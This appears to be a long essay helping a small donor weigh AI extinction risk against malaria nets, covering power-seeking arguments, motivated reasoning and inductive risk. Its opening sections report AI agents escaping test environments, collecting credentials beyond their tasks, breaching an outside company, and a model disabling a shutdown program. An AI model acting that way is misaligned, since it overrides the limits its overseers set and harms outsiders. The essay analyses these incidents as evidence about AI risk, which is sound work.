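OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". Although a company benefits from advertising how powerful its models are, OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it lost control of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says an internal team had noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May.

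The outside investigation also has limits. The researchers had six days on site and could not run the model mainly responsible. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the researchers took no payment and say they stand by their conclusions. They had too much data to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their report as saying they were "not confident we would have detected it".

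The table compares these observations with the tests that the sceptics named.

| What would move the sceptics | Closest observation | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that can copy itself and acquire resources | Models completed many of the separate steps in the UK institute's tests | A system that does all of it and sustains itself without help |
| Avoiding shutdown | A model disabled a shutdown program in some laboratory runs | Resistance despite clear instructions |
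| Seeking power in harmful ways | Hundreds of agents broke into an outside company's systems | An attempt to gain control over people |

The July intrusion comes closest to the last of these tests. It confirms that capable systems sometimes act outside their instructions, cooperate in doing so and harm outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to investigate, among other questions, whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

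Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal post. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also doubted that there would be another warning before it was too late. Her alarm deserves to be taken seriously because she has seen more of the evidence than almost anybody outside OpenAI. But nobody has a way to measure how close we are to a takeover, and she had been forecasting the arrival of transformative AI since at least 2020. A sceptic could say, from the same records, that the agents spent days on an attack that gained them nothing.

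A rough calculation may be more useful to the woman with $2,000 than the word "warning". Suppose she thinks an incident like this was three times as likely to happen by now if AI will eventually cause an existential catastrophe as it was if AI won't. With that ratio, someone who had put the risk at 0.12% would raise it to about 0.36%, and someone who had put it at 20% would raise it to about 43%. Both changes are large, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of more than 100. The ratio is also her own guess, made after she knew what had happened.

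### Whether AI would seek power over people

Theorists had predicted some of this behaviour. Bostrom and others argue that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue things like money, access and its own survival, because they help it achieve that goal. They call this instrumental convergence. If the tendency is strong enough, an AI could be dangerous without hating people, because it could take power from them in pursuit of some other goal.

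Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences establish only a weak version of this idea. He separates three claims:

- power would help agents with many different goals;
- many agents are likely to pursue it;
- many agents are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The danger depends on the last claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

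One argument for the strong claim is that developers will give AI systems slightly wrong goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more experiments. Thorstad replies that this might be a danger if people had to write a machine's goals as simple formulas, but language models already understand far more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

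*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, makes a more formal argument. In a simplified version, an agent must end up in one of four states and stay there, and one of those states is being switched off. If we know nothing about the agent's goals and treat every ranking of the four states as equally likely, being switched off comes top in only a quarter of the rankings, so most possible goals favour staying on. The theorem is more general, and shows that keeping more options open tends to be better under most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards.

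Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count states. In his example, designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, where the agent can move between many harmless activities, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, 97% of the rankings put a Dreamland state first. The theorem would then imply that the agent is likely to choose Dreamland. If we answer that a clever agent would see all 97 states as much the same, we give up the method of counting that made being switched off look unattractive.

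He also denies that we can learn much about real agents by imagining them with rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with the opposite preferences is conceivable, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person, because his upbringing pushed him away from it. Training might push an AI away from such preferences too. The counting argument seems to me weakest here, whatever one thinks of the danger.

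 The argument from counting goals is therefore weak unless somebody adds evidence about what training actually produces.

The records of the July intrusion bear on several points in Thorstad's paper, which appeared a month earlier. I have found no published reply to the paper. The GPT-4o exchange shows that a model can answer a moral question correctly, but in July agents wrote down the right answer and then did the wrong thing, so moral understanding is less protection than he suggests. He also complained that many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goals involved very simple systems, which these agents were not.

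OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This looks like instrumental convergence, but it could equally be a habit that training had rewarded. The agents didn't consistently protect themselves. Some risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others, often when they had little chance of passing their own task.

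Thorstad also argues that a danger must be durable, meaning that people can't easily fix it. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products could make attacks of this kind more than 100 times less likely, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These findings support Thorstad, but OpenAI had not switched these protections on for the test, so they did not prevent the breach.

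His main claim survives all this. The agents wanted to pass a test, and nothing in the records shows them trying to take control of humanity. What his argument does to a donor's estimate is a separate matter. Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step version of the case Thorstad examines, gave each step a probability in 2021, assuming that the earlier steps held:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|
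| People can build powerful AI systems that pursue goals | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity loses control | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Thorstad criticises the arguments for the third and fourth steps. If the woman found this criticism convincing and cut each step to 10%, the total would fall to about 0.2%, still slightly above the sceptics' median. To reach one in a million by cutting only these two steps, she would have to give them a combined chance of about 1 in 200,000. Showing that the usual arguments for them are weak doesn't justify that much confidence that they won't happen. The July intrusion gives her some reason to raise the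 fourth figure, but it is very little evidence about the fifth, the step from machines breaking rules to humanity losing control.

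## Reports from people and organisations who doubted or changed their minds

Some people who once meant to work on extinction risk have described why they stopped believing in it. Others came to believe in it after years of criticising it. The woman with $2,000 can learn from these accounts how such beliefs form and what pressures the believers noticed, but not whether AI is dangerous, because people can accept a true claim for a bad reason.

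The weight she gives a witness should depend on what that person would have said if the facts were different. Suppose a researcher would warn about AI nine times in ten if it were dangerous and eight times in ten if it were safe. His warning then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.125. If he would warn only one time in ten when AI was safe, the same warning would multiply the odds by nine. People who have changed their minds have at least shown that they can say something else, though they may have changed for reasons other than evidence.

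### How small allowances add up

Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at an effective altruism organisation, thought the movement was prone to motivated reasoning. His best illustration in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, 2021) comes from outside the movement. A consultant had studied the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. The company applied no pressure but paid well and offered pleasant trips. About ten years later, the consultant reread the article and saw that almost every choice in it leaned slightly towards the device. Reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable by itself. If ten estimates are each 10% too generous and are multiplied together, the final figure is about 2.6 times what it should be.

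The people in a field can also give a slanted picture even when they are all honest. A friend of Zhang's who traded cryptocurrency pointed out that most new crypto companies made sense only if bitcoin was likely to rise at least fivefold. Only people who expected such a rise would join them, so anyone who asked the staff would hear from optimists. Organisations that work on extinction risk attract staff in much the same way, and those staff write most of what a newcomer reads.

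Zhang expected self-deception to be common where people start out wanting a particular answer, seldom find out that they were wrong, and rarely meet respected outsiders who disagree. He thought effective altruism met all these conditions. He admitted that he had left out the movement's better features, such as its habit of open debate.

He reasoned that if wishful thinking were distorting the movement's estimates, most errors should make the organisations look better, and closer inspection should usually lower the figures. He gave several examples.

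| Organisation | Its claim | What a later check found |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | It caused some major career changes | Some of the people gave it a much smaller role when asked in detail |
| Giving What We Can, which collects pledges to donate | About 5% of members would drop out each year | The figure was too optimistic |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Certain charities were highly cost-effective | The errors mostly raised the estimates |
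| Giving Green, which recommends climate charities | Its chosen charities were good value | A critic disagreed with every recommendation they investigated |
| ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster | Its work was extremely cost-effective | An outside reviewer's estimate was lower, though still high |

Only ALLFED works on the kind of risk at issue here, and its reviewer thought it was unusual mainly for publishing its calculation.

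Zhang conceded that his wish to find evidence of bias had influenced which cases he found, and claimed only that the cases were consistent with widespread motivated reasoning. The optimizer's curse predicts the same pattern without any wishful thinking. There are also counterexamples. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that whenever they investigated an AI project, it looked nearly as likely to do harm as good. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills to people in the movement, dropped large parts of its early curriculum after deciding that those parts had little effect.

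A year later Zhang judged that his critique had produced a lot of heat and no useful change that he knew of.

### One answer to two questions

Gregory Lewis, who works in medicine, offers a test people can apply to themselves. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, a man called Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor answers that she cares mainly about human welfare. Oliver then says that giving to the opera is best for human welfare too.

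Suppose there are 100 charities, and Eleanor gives the opera a 5% chance of being the best for welfare, which already allows for its success in the arts. She thinks Oliver is equally likely to be an impartial judge, who would name the opera only if it were best, or an enthusiast, who would name it nine times in ten whether or not it was best. If he names the opera, the chance that he is an enthusiast rises from 50% to about 95%, and the chance that the opera is best rises from 5% to 10%. She should therefore think that he is probably biased and also that his claim is more likely to be true than she thought before. Lewis makes a similar point without numbers, arguing that Oliver could be both biased and right, so she should usually keep talking to him.

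The best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even when the two are correlated. Fast runners usually throw well, but champions train for one event in ways that make them worse at the other. Chance matters too. The fastest server in tennis is rarely the best player, because many others serve nearly as fast and one of them is probably better at the rest of the game.

The same option can be best by different standards without any bias. If the only choices were giving to the opera and punching people in the face, giving to the opera would be better by most standards. Two standards can also measure nearly the same ability, as the 100 metres and 200 metres do. And a claim that something is best by one standard and merely good by others needs much less explanation than a claim that it is best by all of them. Lewis thinks a vegan diet is best for animals and generally better than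 eating meat for the environment and for health, but he would be suspicious of anyone who said it was also the healthiest and tastiest diet possible.

Lewis considers it a warning sign when a new belief doesn't change what someone does. For example, someone becomes convinced that the far future matters more than anything else, then concludes that the charity she already supported is still the best one because it also helps the far future most. Lewis once argued this way for global poverty charities, and he doubts that he decided to stay in medicine on the merits. But a person may have good independent reasons for not changing course, such as a moral view on which merely possible future people don't count.

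A newcomer to effective altruism reported eating more animal products after deciding to judge actions by their consequences, because abstaining took energy they could spend on more important work. They also turned down people collecting for ordinary charities to save money for better ones. Nearly every rough calculation gave the answer they wanted, and they had never checked whether the trade-offs were real.

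Lewis couldn't think of good examples among people who work on the far future, and suspected that his own bias might be the reason. A hypothetical example is a programmer who finds AI the most interesting subject in the world and concludes that humanity's survival depends on programmers who are interested in AI.

### People who came to doubt the danger

One mathematician and computer scientist who had considered working on AI safety described almost exactly that temptation. Their skills already brought them money, enjoyment and respect, and work on preventing extinction would have added the cosmic importance that was missing.

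The mathematician also noticed that people write the size of the future as a power of ten, which makes enormous figures easy to produce, but usually write risks as percentages, which makes tiny risks look absurd. The survey in which members of the public gave far lower estimates in odds than in percentages suggests this worry was justified.

A third suspicion concerned language. People who hear "self-driving car" may imagine a driver with intentions, whereas "pre-driven car" is a reminder that engineers wrote the rules. After rewording the arguments for AI risk in this way, the mathematician no longer found any of them convincing. Rewording is useful against loose talk, but it works less well on recent events. Even if we describe the July intrusion as programs issuing commands that their operators had not approved, strangers still had access to Hugging Face's systems.

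Finding these biases was a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't justify the mathematician's new position that there is a good argument for putting the chance of AI safety work being effective below 10⁻⁵⁰. Having avoided small probabilities because the zeros look silly is not evidence that this probability is so small.

Another doubter still does some work on AI safety but gives a tenth of his income to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thinks the movement assumes too readily that any problem has a solution. After an unsuccessful trial at one of its organisations, he learned that someone there had found him "a bit of a downer", though his colleagues elsewhere thought he was unusually cheerful.

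His calculation starts with a 6% chance that AI kills everyone. He supposes that some measures could remove a tenth of that risk, and puts the chance of identifying them at 10% and the chance of then carrying them out at another 10%. That would save an expected 480,000 of the eight billion people now alive. At $4,000 a life, nets could save as many for $1.92 billion, so the AI programme would have to cost less than that to be better value. But he thinks both of the 10% figures are much too high. If each were 1%, the programme would save an expected 4,800 lives and would have to cost less than about $19 million.

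A commenter objected that people can reach almost any total by splitting a claim into steps and giving each step a reasonable-sounding number. The objection applies to this calculation and to most others in the field. The donor is a more credible witness than most because he gives his money to a cause that competes with his own work. But his evidence is about his colleagues' optimism, which doesn't rule out that the problem they work on can be solved.

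Confidence can also grow within a social circle. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained his unease about estimates as high as an 80% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070. He argued that people who fear AI have spent years finding and spreading arguments for the danger, while hardly anyone earns a living by looking for arguments against it. He doubted that a close-knit community would correct for this. If he is right, when a newcomer finds ten arguments for alarm and two against, the imbalance partly reflects how many people were looking for each kind.

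Alexey Guzey complains in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk* that people who make a career out of a danger come to need the danger. He asks what Yudkowsky would do with his life if AI turned out not to threaten humanity. He makes an exception for an asteroid due to arrive in ten years, since people would deal with it and move on.

The incentive he describes is real, but it exists in every job that depends on a problem. Malaria researchers would lose their jobs if malaria vanished. People who work on a speculative cause, however, have nothing like clinic records to check their beliefs against, so it matters more how much they would lose by changing their minds. Someone with savings and skills that other employers want can admit a mistake more easily than someone whose income, friends and reputation all depend on the cause.

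### A critic who came to fund the cause

Karnofsky's views moved in the other direction, and he recorded them publicly as they changed. GiveWell (2010) published his opinion that AI carried enormous risks, but that the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on them, was not a strong opportunity for donors.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why he doubted the institute's plan to work out in advance what goals would make an extremely powerful AI safe. He imagined that the institute had produced a design it thought safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

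He thought tools would be safer than agents. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but doesn't act on the result. He expected advanced AI to work like this by default, and complained that the institute had published almost nothing on this possibility. He also doubted that the institute was well run, and concluded that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. Yet he already considered existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

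The most important change he describes in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) is in how he interpreted experts' silence. Few computer scientists had endorsed the institute's arguments, and he had assumed that they knew of strong objections but weren't bothering to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

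Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), whose message was much the same as the institute's. Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted wide attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The critics Karnofsky read didn't convince him, and no AI researcher he came across used his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden objections did not exist. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through rewards, which seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools.

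Karnofsky's change of mind is better evidence than most stories of conversion, because his earlier view implied a prediction that failed. But most of what he learned only removed a reason for doubt. If computer scientists had hardly considered the danger, their silence was not evidence for or against it. His expectation about tools now seems mistaken, since companies build agents on purpose, but his distrust of safety plans that nobody can test seems much better justified.

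Karnofsky also asked whether he had held his old views out of stubbornness, or to avoid being linked with low-status people. It didn't feel that way to him, and he remembered considering the possibility at the time. On Mele's account of self-deception, this is only mildly reassuring, because a person can reason carefully and still be misled by a wish. The same doubt applies to his new views. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had close ties to the movement, but thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. He may be right, but he had no way of measuring its influence.

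The ties later became closer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers lived in Karnofsky's house and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them.

Even after changing his mind, Karnofsky thought that people with very little time to investigate could reasonably support GiveWell's top charities instead of speculative work. He also said he wouldn't necessarily call readers unreasonable for still holding his old views.

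### When organisations change course

Karnofsky's change of mind affected large sums because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to a few people's judgement. The organisation began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. By early 2015 he accepted that the risk was real but wondered whether others were now dealing with it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. Open Philanthropy decided to add money to that programme, and in 2016 Karnofsky argued publicly that AI risk was an outstanding cause. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, says he left in April 2024.

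80,000 Hours had long ranked AI among the most pressing problems, but in 2025 it announced that it would shift its new effort to helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030.

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so these decisions are not two independent opinions in favour of the cause. Zhang left Open Philanthropy off his list of organisations that outsiders should evaluate, because so much of the movement relied on its money that he didn't expect anyone to judge it freely.

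A convinced funder also creates jobs for convinced people, who then produce more research and arguments. Any field grows this way, including those that study real dangers. But the growing number of professionals who worry about AI is therefore partly a result of the funder's decision, so it can't be used to confirm that the decision was right.

### Maximising and the collapse of FTX

In September 2022 Karnofsky criticised an idea he had previously thought beyond dispute, that people should do as much good as possible. He argues in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022) that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. People in the effective altruism movement can't define or measure the good they want to maximise, and they disagree about whether having more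 people in the distant future would be better or worse.

He imagined that 80% of the movement's utilitarians thought their theory required honesty and 20% thought it didn't. The community would then be unusually dishonest, and the behaviour of the 20% might change what seemed sensible to the rest. He believed this had mostly not happened, because people in the movement were moderate in practice, whatever their theory implied.

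One commenter thought moderation was the stronger temptation, since people want to be liked and to live normal lives. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, disagreed with Karnofsky's reassurance and argued that a maximising outlook was already causing substantial damage.

Two months after Karnofsky's warning, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's most prominent donors, and his foundation had committed more than $100 million, mostly to projects meant to improve the long-term future. He had let his trading firm use billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

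Earlier in 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would play and keep playing. Playing ten rounds would raise the expected value by about 22%, but the chance that anything survived would be about 1 in 840.

This kind of reasoning may not have caused the fraud, since people also steal for ordinary reasons. In messages to a journalist after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Karnofsky became more worried, and said that if he wrote his warning again, the reassuring part would be quite different.

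These reports matter to someone deciding how far to follow a conclusion she may have talked herself into, though they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If she donates to prevent a danger that turns out not to exist, the only loss is the good the money could have done elsewhere. But if she comes to think the cause excuses lying or breaking promises, she will harm other people if the danger isn't real, and may harm them even if it is.

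### Motives on the other side

Doubt can be comfortable too. An AI researcher who decides that extinction risk is nonsense can go on with work he enjoys without wondering whether it might kill people.

AI companies have motives both to reassure people and to warn them. Reassurance helps the companies sell products and avoid regulation, while warnings advertise how powerful their systems are and can encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A calm or alarming tone is therefore not enough to show that a company's statement is honest.

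Selection also affects which sceptics a donor hears from. Most people who find the idea of AI catastrophe silly never write about it, so she won't read their reasons, good or bad. Those who do write are often fascinated or annoyed by the subject. People seldom publish an essay about holding the same view for ten years, so dramatic changes of mind look more common than they are.

Lewis warns that accusations of bias are easy to return and hard to settle. For example, Oliver could reply to Eleanor that her narrow idea of welfare has prejudiced her against the opera. Criticising one's own side can also bring rewards. A reader of Zhang's critique felt a strong urge to vote for any comment criticising effective altruism, mostly because its members pride themselves on self-criticism, and wondered whether the same points would have been as popular if an outsider had made them.

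## Weighing a false alarm against a neglected danger

People who can't settle whether a danger is real can still compare what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, q the chance that an effort averts it if it is, B the value saved in that case, and C the opportunity cost, which the donor pays whatever happens. Expected value favours acting if

p × q × B > C.

Suppose p is 5%, q is 1 in 10,000, B is a million lives and C is one life. Then 0.05 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 5, so the effort saves five lives in expectation and gives up one. It will almost certainly save nobody, since the chance that the danger is real and the effort averts it is only 1 in 200,000. If the other figures stay the same, acting is the better choice as long as p is above 1%. If the woman has talked herself into raising p from 0.5% to 5%, the correct expected saving is 0.5 lives, and she should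 buy the nets.

Efforts can also backfire. Let h be the chance that the effort brings about the catastrophe when it would otherwise have been avoided. If this can happen only when the danger is real, the left side becomes

p × (q − h) × B.

With h at 0.9 in 10,000, this is 0.05 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 0.5. The effort still does more good than harm, but it now saves half a life in expectation and loses a whole one. This reverses the verdict, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a forum post by someone who had spent two years in the field, gives a possible example. It suggests that Open Philanthropy may have raised the risk of extinction by giving millions of dollars to OpenAI.

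An effort might even create a new danger. In the first example the danger has a 95% chance of being imaginary, so a chance of about 1 in 240,000 of creating a real one would cancel the advantage of acting, and no donor can measure a probability that small.

### What each mistake costs

The loss from a false alarm is at least the lives that the money could have saved. GiveWell (2021, revised November 2025) estimates that from 2022 to 2024 its recommended charities saved a life for, on average, between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets). At the price for nets, $2,000 saves about 0.36 of a life, well below the one life that the forum commenter assumed. A C of one life therefore corresponds to a gift of about $5,500.

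The next gift will probably do less good than these averages suggest. In GiveWell's illustration, a charity spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst and saves a life for every $5,000, then spends another $2 million elsewhere at $8,000 a life. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) warns that extra money will do less good than in the past couple of years, and notes that GiveWell has lowered the standard a programme must meet from eight times its benchmark to six. If the cost of the next life saved rose in the same proportion, $5,500 would become about $7,300, and the $2,000 would save about 0.27 of a life. These estimates are imprecise, since GiveWell calls all its figures "extremely rough". But the more other people give to nets, the less good the woman forgoes by giving her money to a false alarm.

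False alarms can also damage credibility and lead to harmful policies. The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 ended after several hundred people had developed a paralysing illness. In the first example, the verdict would be reversed if a false alarm did further harm equivalent to about 4.2 lives lost. One private gift is unlikely to do that much damage, but a successful campaign for a bad law easily could. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. If restrictions on AI delayed a malaria-ending discovery by one year, they would still save lives on balance as long as they cut the chance of losing all eight billion people by more than about 1 in 13,000. If they had no effect on that chance, the delay would lead to around 600,000 deaths without saving anyone.

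The loss from neglecting a real danger is B multiplied by the chance that the effort would have worked. Officials can learn from a mistaken vaccination campaign, but nobody can try again after extinction. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, though B already includes that permanence if it counts everyone who would die and, for people who think future lives matter equally, everyone who would have lived. The death of a child who lacked a bed net is also permanent, and a donor who gives extinction extra weight for its permanence counts the same loss twice.

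The woman's choice is easier to reverse than humanity's. If she buys nets this year and the danger turns out to be more serious than she thought, she can usually donate to prevention next year. She loses that chance only if the catastrophe comes first or the work had to start this year.

### How much proof to demand

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgements, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide how much is enough. They should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable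 chain reaction.

The philosopher Heather Douglas developed the idea of inductive risk. The paper *Inductive Risk* quotes her advice that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real one, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

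Both practices fit the formula, which favours acting when p is greater than C ÷ (q × B). In the first example this threshold is 1%. It falls to 0.1% if ten times as many lives are at stake, and rises to 10% if the effort takes ten times the resources.

One objection to Rudner is that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. The objection is useful to a donor even if it doesn't describe how scientists work, because she needs to keep the stakes out of p. If she raises p because extinction would be terrible, and then multiplies it by B, she counts the stakes twice.

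People on both sides of the argument about AI can appeal to inductive risk. Those who mostly fear extinction will ask developers to prove that their systems are safe, while those who mostly fear diverting money from sick children or passing oppressive laws will ask for proof that the danger is real. They could settle the matter with the formula if they agreed on q, B and C, but they dispute those numbers.

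### The Challenger and the low bar

An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI does today. Price (2023), a philosopher who used to direct research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people who dismiss the danger bear a much heavier burden of proof than those who take it seriously. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

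His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals in its booster rockets had failed after a freezing night. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that NASA should wait. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's managers later said they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

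Price thinks we should hold AI to a much stricter standard than the shuttle, since it might kill eight billion people rather than a crew of seven. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk. The lowest estimate of extinction from AI in Hadshar's summary, Fodor's 0.0005%, is 50 times that limit, and the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament is 38,000 times. But the limit is for a single flight, and the forecasts cover decades. Someone who took one flight a day for a century would have about a 0.37% chance of a serious accident, almost the same as the superforecasters' figure. Whether their figure exceeds Price's limit therefore depends on how one converts flights into years.

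The rule seems to prohibit almost anything, because people can always imagine a bigger disaster. Price accepts that this version of Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry, and says that any practical answer has to rely on expert judgement. But he thinks the worry is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". He also denies that the shuttle engineers had solid statistics. They had no large trials to draw on either, and people who manage risks usually have to work with rough and disputed estimates.

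This is a good answer to Nature's editors, who would have needed very strong evidence to dismiss the danger, but it is less helpful to a donor. NASA could have removed most of the extra risk at little cost by waiting for warmer weather, so q was close to one and C was small. If the donor's q is 1 in 10,000 or less, even a high p may not justify the gift. The Thiokol engineers also understood the part that failed better than anyone, whereas Price admits that leading AI researchers disagree.

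His rule also covers attempts to prevent a disaster. If we should take seriously a small chance that AI destroys humanity, we should take just as seriously a small chance that a safety project destroys it.

### When nobody can tell help from harm

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea whether any act makes the world better in the long run, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a woman's life, and Hitler is her distant descendant. Even small acts affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so their unforeseeable effects are probably far larger than the ones we can foresee.

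Greaves replied in 2016 that many unforeseeable effects cancel out. If sparing a stranger is as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth as to cause it, the bandit can ignore both possibilities, as Ord and colleagues ignored the chance that dropping a pencil ends the world. She thinks the real problem arises when we have particular reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness. Research on AI safety, for example, may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also make AI more useful and so speed up its development.

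A clueless donor can't say whether q is larger than h. Suppose every value of q − h from −0.5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 seems equally defensible to her. The result then lies between a loss of 2.5 lives and a gain of five. If she takes the midpoint, the project saves 1.25 lives and narrowly beats the nets. But if she chose the ends of the range arbitrarily, the midpoint is arbitrary too, and a slightly different range could reverse the answer. Some philosophers conclude that neither option is better for her. Others reply that she has to choose something, and that a rough average is a better guide than none.

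A further problem, studied in recent work on unawareness, is that people can't assign a probability to a possibility nobody has thought of. Lord Kelvin, for example, could not allow for radioactivity when he calculated the age of the Earth. If a project's most important effects are among these possibilities, even a wide range of estimates will leave them out.

A commenter on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* asked its author to choose between two claims. The first was that safety work is slightly more likely to help than to harm, which would still be a reason to do it. The second was that we have no idea whether it helps or harms, which would give us no more reason to support it than to oppose it. The author chose the second and leaned towards causes whose effects are easier to trace, such as looking after one's family, but admitted that direct help can also have unforeseen effects,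 since a child they helped up after a skateboard accident might become a tyrant.

The admission means that nets have the same problem. A child saved from malaria will have descendants, and the size of the population may affect everything from economic growth to the climate. Cluelessness therefore doesn't favour nets unless near effects deserve more weight than distant ones. A donor who counts only people alive today, as the forum commenter did, avoids much of the problem, because she needs to know only whether a project makes extinction in the next few decades more or less likely. That can be very hard to judge, but it is easier for some projects. An asteroid search, for example, is less likely to increase the risk than a grant to a company building the technology the donor fears.

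### Whether a cautious donor should want humanity to survive

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) that an altruist who dislikes risk might have to prefer a painless end to humanity over work that secures its survival. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Chance |
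|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | almost all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

A gift to an imaginary Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely by 6 in 10 billion. It makes the long happy future more likely by 3 in 10 billion, the middling one by 2, and the long miserable one by 1. The last effect is crucial, and Pettigrew reasons that people who try to secure a long and happy future may make it long without making it happy. Some may make things worse directly, as when virologists create more dangerous viruses to prepare for them, or when safety researchers describe attacks that others could copy.

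Pettigrew then replaces expected value with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. His example is a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected value favours the second reserve, but choosing the first seems reasonable. In Buchak's theory, a person adjusts the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. In his worked case, Pettigrew raises these probabilities to the power of 1.5, which makes the even chance of 100 species worth about 35.

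This adjustment cuts the chance of the best outcome, the long happy future, from one in a million to one in a billion, and raises the weight on the long miserable future by half. The next table separates the gift's two most important effects.

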